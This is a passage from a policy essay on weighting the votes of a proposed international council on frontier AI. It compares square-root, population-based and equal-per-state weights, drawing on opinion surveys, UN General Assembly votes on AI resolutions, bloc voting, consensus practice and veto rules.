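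People in some countries are also readier to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. In India, 73% agree that AI regulation and safeguards are adequate, and a majority also say there is too much regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who say regulation is needed. If this habit raises agreement equally on every question, it can be removed by subtracting a country's average, as in the exercise with Pew's figures, or by looking at changes over time, but it still affects comparisons between countries on a single question.

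The form of the question can even reverse the regional pattern. Ipsos asks separately about excitement and nervousness, and in 2026 it found that the same people often feel both. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asks people to weigh one against the other, and reports that more people are concerned than excited overall. By that measure, Indonesia and Brazil no longer look enthusiastic. Only 14% of Indonesians and 10% of Brazilians are more excited than concerned, compared with 17% of Germans and 22% of Swedes. The claim that Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI is therefore weaker than it looks, though differences between the surveys' samples may also explain part of the gap between their results.

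Finally, most of these questions are about feelings, but a council would vote on measures, and opinion on the two can move differently. Between 2022 and 2024, for example, worry rose but demand for regulation did not. Support for regulation also depends heavily on the question. Across the 47 countries, 70% say that regulation is needed, but only 41% chose it when the Google–Ipsos survey offered a choice between protecting industries through regulation and advancing science and medicine. A real proposal would have drawbacks, sponsors and opponents, and national campaigns might make opinion swing more widely than any survey has recorded.

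### What follows for the weights

Even a swing of half a point is far larger than the random variation from individual votes in any state, so the only question is whether σ is smaller in larger countries.

If the fitted exponent for the 17 countries is right to within two standard errors, India would need between about 120 and 420 times Singapore's power for a citizen of each to have the same chance of being pivotal. The ratio would be 242 if power were proportional to population and 140 under the 0.9-power rule, and the survey data are not precise enough to show which is better. Allowing for the unrepresentative samples lowers the bottom of the range to perhaps 80. The square-root rule's ratio of 15.5 would give equal chances only if about 14 Indians in 15 took no part in the opinion movements the surveys record, and their opinions did not move together in some other way.

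On this evidence, I think there is a strong case against square-root weights as a way to give citizens equal chances of being pivotal, but only a weak case for exactly proportional weights over ones that rise a little more slowly than population.

Worldwide swings matter mainly to drafters who want the council's margin to track the popular margin. The worldwide swing was about 0.8 times the national one in Pew's questions on trust, and about 1.4 times in the changes from 2022 to 2024. Dividing half the votes equally among states and half by population works best when this ratio is about 1.2, so the surveys fit that scheme fairly well for a period that includes a shock like ChatGPT. In quieter years the worldwide swing was much smaller, and the best share to divide equally would shrink with it.

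The weights would make no difference to some proposals. Majorities in 46 of the 47 countries say AI regulation is needed, and at least 60% in every country support international laws on AI. If delegates followed those majorities, a general commitment to regulate would pass under any of the voting rules.

The choice between regulation and innovation is much closer. Suppose the seven council members in the Google–Ipsos survey formed their own council. Only India prefers regulation, by 54% to 46%. It has 63% of the seven countries' citizens, so under population weights and a simple majority it would outvote the other six. Under square-root weights it would have 37% of the votes and lose. If all the citizens voted together, about 49% would choose regulation and 51% innovation, so only the square-root council would match the popular majority. That popular margin is smaller than the sampling error,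 and India could not decide alone if China were a member. But the example shows that the size of national swings matters little when one state has more citizens than all the others combined.

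## Whether governments vote as their citizens would

The simplest model of two-tier voting assumes that a country's delegate votes in the council as the majority of its citizens would. Surveys can show how that majority moves from issue to issue, but not whether the delegate follows it. Foreign ministries usually decide how to vote on a UN resolution without a debate in parliament, and on most resolutions hardly any citizens have an opinion for them to follow.

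The model can represent how closely a government follows its citizens with a single number, r. The government follows the majority at home on a share r of proposals and decides the rest as if by tossing a coin, for reasons unconnected with its citizens' opinions. If r = 1, it always votes with the majority, like Penrose's delegate. If r = 0.5, it votes with the majority three times in four, because half the coin tosses match the majority's view.

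A citizen who is pivotal at home now changes her state's vote only with probability r, so her influence is multiplied by r. To restore it, drafters would have to give her state 1/r times as much power, which would reward governments for ignoring their citizens. Minimising the democracy deficit would instead give the state less weight. If states vote independently, a state's best weight is r times the expected size of its majority, because a vote that follows citizens less closely is poorer evidence of what they want. A government with r = 0.1 would need ten times the usual power under Penrose's aim but would get a tenth of the usual weight under Kirsch and Toth's.

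### Citizens who cannot remove their government

Where citizens cannot remove the government, a citizen has practically no chance of being pivotal, even when national opinion is tied. Giving the state more council votes does not help, because she can affect the council only by changing her state's vote. Such a government may still follow public opinion closely, because it fears unrest or wants to govern well. Her opinion then helps to predict the state's vote, which Grimmett calls conditional influence, but she still cannot change that vote.

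In the ten-member council, China is the clear case of a state whose citizens do not choose their government. (Singapore holds elections, though the same party has governed since 1959.) China has 35% of the ten states' citizens, and they have no influence under any of the weights meant to make citizens equal. The power goes to whoever instructs China's delegate. If the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top of China's Communist Party, decided by majority and each was equally likely to say yes or no, each would have about a 15% chance of deciding the council's vote, compared with 1.4 in 100 million for an Indian citizen.

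People disagree about whether drafters should still count citizens of countries without free elections. One argument against counting them comes from the US Constitution of 1787, which counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a person when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Enslaved people could not vote, so counting them gave slaveholders more seats to defend slavery. Penrose's wording also supports leaving these citizens out, because he tied a nation's power to its electorate, and a country without free elections arguably has no electorate.

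Those who would count everyone answer that AI will affect Chinese people whether or not they can vote, and that a treaty lasts longer than most governments. A treaty that excluded dictatorships in 1985 would have excluded South Korea, which has elected its presidents freely since 1987. Someone would also have to certify which states qualify, and the council's members would be judging their rivals. China, one of the two countries that matter most to frontier AI, would presumably not sign a treaty that gave its people no weight.

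The second group has the better practical case, at least for a council meant to restrain the states that build frontier AI. But it justifies China's votes by the need for China's consent, which does not explain why those votes should grow with China's population. Removing China's weight would not make population weights workable either, because India could then decide every vote alone under a simple majority.

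### How much of an election is about AI

In a democracy the question is how far an election settles the government's position on AI. Voters choose between parties on taxes, immigration, the economy and much else. Suppose that two parties take opposite positions on AI and that each party's lead varies from election to election for many reasons, of which public opinion on AI is one. If everything follows bell curves, the chance that the winner holds the majority's view on AI is

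1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

where s is the share of the variation in election results that comes from opinion on AI. If s is 1%, the winner agrees with the majority on AI 53% of the time, and if s is 25%, 67% of the time. AI must therefore be one of the main issues before elections carry much information about it.

This matters less for two reasons. First, both parties can adopt a popular position on AI, so the government follows the majority even though AI did not decide the election. Second, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote does not fall when an election covers many issues. If the vote is otherwise tied, she picks the government. Provided that the parties differ on AI, she also determines all its council votes until the next election, even though she may well have picked it for its tax policy.

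The United States' record on AI at the UN suggests that a change of government can matter more than a change in public opinion. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states co-sponsored and which passed without a vote in March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It also voted for a resolution on military AI that year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025, under a new president, it voted against a similar resolution, warning of "a global governance regime". In February 2026, 117 states voted to approve the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, AP reported.

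Surveys found no similar shift in American opinion. Americans' views on AI changed less between 2022 and 2024 than those of people in any other council member that Gillespie and colleagues followed, and in 2025 more Americans feared too little federal regulation than too much. An American could want federal rules and still distrust the UN, though most Americans also support international laws on AI. One country and a handful of votes are not enough to estimate r, but they make a value close to 1 hard to believe.

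Unreliable governments also change the best weights. In the ten-member council with worldwide and national swings of equal size, minimising the democracy deficit gives India 24.3% of the votes and Singapore 4.6%. If every government has r = 0.5 and their lapses are independent of one another, India's best share falls to 14.6% and Singapore's rises to 8.3%. Each vote is then a noisy reading of worldwide opinion, and averaging many readings works better than relying on two large ones. Without a worldwide swing, the lapses shrink all the weights equally and leave each country's share unchanged. The effect of unreliability depends heavily on whether the lapses are independent, and governments that vote in blocs make the same ones.

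### What a bloc gains under each rule

Square-root weights give several small states more total weight than one large state with the same population. If k states of equal population vote together, they have √k times the weight of a single country of their combined size. The 27 members of the European Union have about 450 million people and India has about 1,450 million. The EU members together would have 2.4 times India's weight, with under a third of its population. If the EU were one country, it would have a little over half of India's weight.

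The next table imagines a body of all 193 UN members and gives the share of votes under each rule.

| Rule | 27 EU members together | India | EU weight, India = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | 14.0% | 0.5% | 27 |
| Square root of population | 11.1% | 4.6% | 2.4 |
| Half equal, half by population | 9.7% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| Proportional to population | 5.5% | 17.7% | 0.3 |

Only population weights give a bloc as many votes as a single country with the same population. The half-and-half scheme favours the EU less than the square root does, which is perhaps surprising because it gives Malta as many fixed votes as India.

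Voting together is also an advantage in itself, whatever the weights. Gelman (2003) shows this in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* with nine voters who decide by simple majority, each equally likely to vote yes or no. A bloc is a group that first votes internally and then casts all its votes for the side that won the internal vote.

| Arrangement | Pivot probability inside a bloc | Outside | Average |
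| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No blocs | – | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0 | 20.8% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | – | 25.0% |

If three of nine voters form a bloc, their chance of casting the deciding vote rises from 27.3% to 39.1%, while the other six voters' chance falls to 15.6%. The six can improve their chance by forming two blocs of their own, but then everyone has 25%, less than the 27.3% they started with. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off, though here the selfish move is to cooperate with a few others. The three blocs aren't stable either, because everyone would do better by merging them into one, which restores simple majority voting. Gelman suggests that this may help to explain why political coalitions keep forming and breaking up.

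A lone bloc gives its members the highest pivot probability, or chance of casting the deciding vote, when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. In a body of 193, that is 19 members, and the EU is not far off with 27. If the other 166 states voted independently and all states had equal votes, Gelman's formula would give each EU member a pivot probability of about 15%, compared with 5.7% without blocs. Every other state's would fall to 0.7%. If the whole Assembly then formed seven blocs of about the EU's size, each state's pivot probability would be 4.8%, lower than without blocs.

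The model requires members who lose the internal vote to go along with the result. If EU governments voted alike only because they agreed, their votes would reflect correlated opinion, and no government would be giving up its own position. In practice, they vote alike partly because they agree and partly because those who disagree go along. Other countries also join them. In November 2025, Denmark explained a vote on rural poverty on behalf of all 27 EU members and ten other countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, according to *EU Explanation of vote* (2025) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Those 37 states would have over three times India's square-root weight with about half its population.

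A treaty could count a bloc of states that vote together as one state. The EU's combined square-root weight would then fall from 2.4 times India's to 0.56 times. Its members would have a strong incentive to deny that they are a bloc, and the rule would not cover looser groups.

### How states have lined up on AI

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft excludes military uses, supports a UN role in discussing AI for development, and affirms that states must protect human rights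 throughout the life of an AI system. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

Little in the debate concerned whether to regulate AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but raised a concern similar to Ireland's, asking for respect for the mandates of the existing panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part in the next dialogue. Majorities in nearly every surveyed country want AI regulation, so the split between governments has little to do with any split among citizens. If they voted as the statements imply, the UK and the Netherlands were both on the losing side, although demand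 for regulation is highest there among the ten council members.

Opinion surveys and voting theory both rely on questions that citizens could answer. A council overseeing frontier AI would probably spend much of its time on points that citizens could not answer, such as Ireland's about the sequence of UN processes.

EconoTimes identifies most of the 57 opponents. If the UK and all the EU members voted as their statements suggest, they account for 36 of the 57 together with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway. These 36 states have 13% of the world's people and 18% of the square-root weight. On the other side, Russia, its co-sponsors, Mexico and apparently Cuba have 4% of the people and 5% of the weight. Neither news report gives the votes of India and China, which matter most to any weighted count.

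We can still make a rough estimate by assuming that every unnamed state has the average size of the rest. The table gives the yes side's share of the weight, first among states that voted yes or no and then among all 193 members.

| Weights | India and China in favour: of votes cast | Of all members | Both abstaining: of votes cast | Of all members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | 58% | 41% | 58% | 41% |
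| Square root | 62% | 46% | 58% | 38% |
| Population | 76% | 62% | 58% | 27% |

The UN ignores abstentions, and counted that way the draft passes under all three rules in both cases. Penrose's model has no abstentions, but a treaty that set its quota as a share of total weight would in effect count them as votes against. The draft would then reach half of the weight only under population weights, and only if India and China voted for it. Drafters could easily overlook the quota clause, but in this vote it would have mattered more than the choice of weights.

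By November 2026 the United States and Europe were opposing Russia together, which was a new alignment. The Assembly had set up the scientific panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). When the Second Committee voted on digital technology later that year, only Argentina and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). The United States and Russia were on the same side on military AI, and Russia and China voted with America's allies on the panel's members.

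Voting partners change often, which gives some support to Felsenthal and Machover's view that a treaty should not build in today's alliances. The EU is the exception, since its members mostly vote together whoever is on the other side. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, has 134 members, enough to win any vote in the Assembly. But it split on the Russian draft, where Paraguay voted no, Zambia abstained and only 79 states voted yes.

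### Consensus and the threat of a vote

Weights seem to matter little if nobody votes, and international bodies often negotiate until no member objects.

The habit of deciding by consensus has weakened at the UN. The Second Committee approved 14 of 16 texts by consensus at one meeting in 2023 (United Nations, *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality*). At one meeting in 2024, it voted on one of 15 texts (United Nations, *Second Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions including on Eradicating Rural Poverty*). In November 2026, it voted on nine of 12 texts at one meeting (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development*, 2026) and on 12 of 13 at the next. These are single meetings, so they may exaggerate the change. In the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 49 of 63 texts went to recorded votes in 2025, by the United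 Nations' count.

Most of these votes were lopsided. The Second Committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3 and one on trade by 134 to 3, with 47 abstentions. The three opponents of the trade text, Argentina, Israel and the United States, have 5% of the world's people and 3% of the square-root weight. States that ask for a vote they are certain to lose presumably want to record their objection, and no weighting would help them win.

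Weights can still shape a consensus, because negotiators know what would happen if they failed to reach one. Suppose the council has to decide how strict a rule should be, and the share of each country's citizens who say AI regulation is needed serves as a proxy for the strictness its government wants. That share is available for nine of the ten members and ranges from 48% in India to 80% in Britain. Under a simple majority, no stricter or looser position can beat that of the weighted median member, so the others may as well agree to it without a vote.

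With square-root or population weights, the state in the middle is China, at a strictness of 64. With equal votes it is Japan, at 69, which is not much higher. If China stays out, India decides the outcome under population weights and the agreed strictness drops to 48, while under square-root weights Singapore is in the middle, at 68. In all these cases the weights would decide the result without a recorded vote.

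The threat of being outvoted works only on states that would obey the result. A government that can leave the council and keep building frontier AI can ignore the weighted median position and bargain based on what it could do alone. When the council decides by consensus, voting weights therefore matter mainly among members without that option, such as Indonesia, Brazil and the Netherlands. They matter less, perhaps much less, for the United States and China, and I expect both to ask for a veto rather than argue about how weights should scale with population.

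### Vetoes and high quotas

A veto changes a council far more than any choice of weights does. The next table shows the ten-member council with a veto each for the United States and China, still under a simple majority, assuming that states vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Weights | Proposals that pass | Banzhaf power of the United States and China, each | Banzhaf power of India |
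| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square root | 22% | 43% | 7% |
| Population | 22% | 44% | 6% |
| One state, one vote | 16% | 32% | 7% |

Without vetoes, India's power is about 50% under the first two rules and 25% with equal votes. With vetoes, India has at most a sixth of the power of the United States, even when its weight is four times as large. The choice between square-root and population weights, which mattered so much to small countries before, now makes little difference to the largest ones. One of the two vetoes would also belong to a government that its citizens cannot remove.

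High quotas act in a similar way, though they don't favour particular states by name. Under unanimity, the extreme case, only one proposal in 1,024 passes if the ten states vote independently. When a proposal on frontier AI fails, companies continue to develop models under their own countries' laws, so a high quota favours governments that are content with this. A government that wants binding limits gains little from a fair share of the votes if proposals almost never pass.

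Drafters could reverse the default. Members of the World Trade Organization adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. An AI council could likewise keep its inspectors' order to pause a training run in force unless members voted to lift it, and a high quota would then protect the order. I doubt that the states with frontier developers would accept this, but it shows that whether a high quota is cautious depends on what happens when members fail to agree.

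### Where each weighting is most exposed

Governments that don't answer to their citizens weaken the case for population weights more than the case for other rules. In the ten-member council, population weights give China about 50% more votes than square-root weights do. The case for population weights also weakens most when governments are merely unreliable in following their citizens' opinion and opinion shifts together worldwide, because the best weights are then more equal across states than population weights are. Neither problem much affects the case for one state, one vote, because its defenders never claimed that a state's vote expresses its citizens' opinion.

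Bloc voting distorts equal votes per state the most, since the EU has 27 votes to India's one. Among the rules meant to give citizens equal influence, it distorts square-root weights the most. By Penrose's own formula, a population of 450 million that votes as one should have a weight of 21 for every 38 of India's, but under square-root weights the EU's members would together hold 92. The fixed share has a milder version of the same problem, which worsens as the share grows. Population weights avoid this problem.

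Vetoes reduce the differences between all the weightings, but high quotas don't. Under high quotas, population weights are again the worst for small states, which can lose all their power. With square-root weights, they keep roughly their share. Consensus weakens any rule chosen for the sake of citizens' influence, because citizens cannot see which governments gave way.
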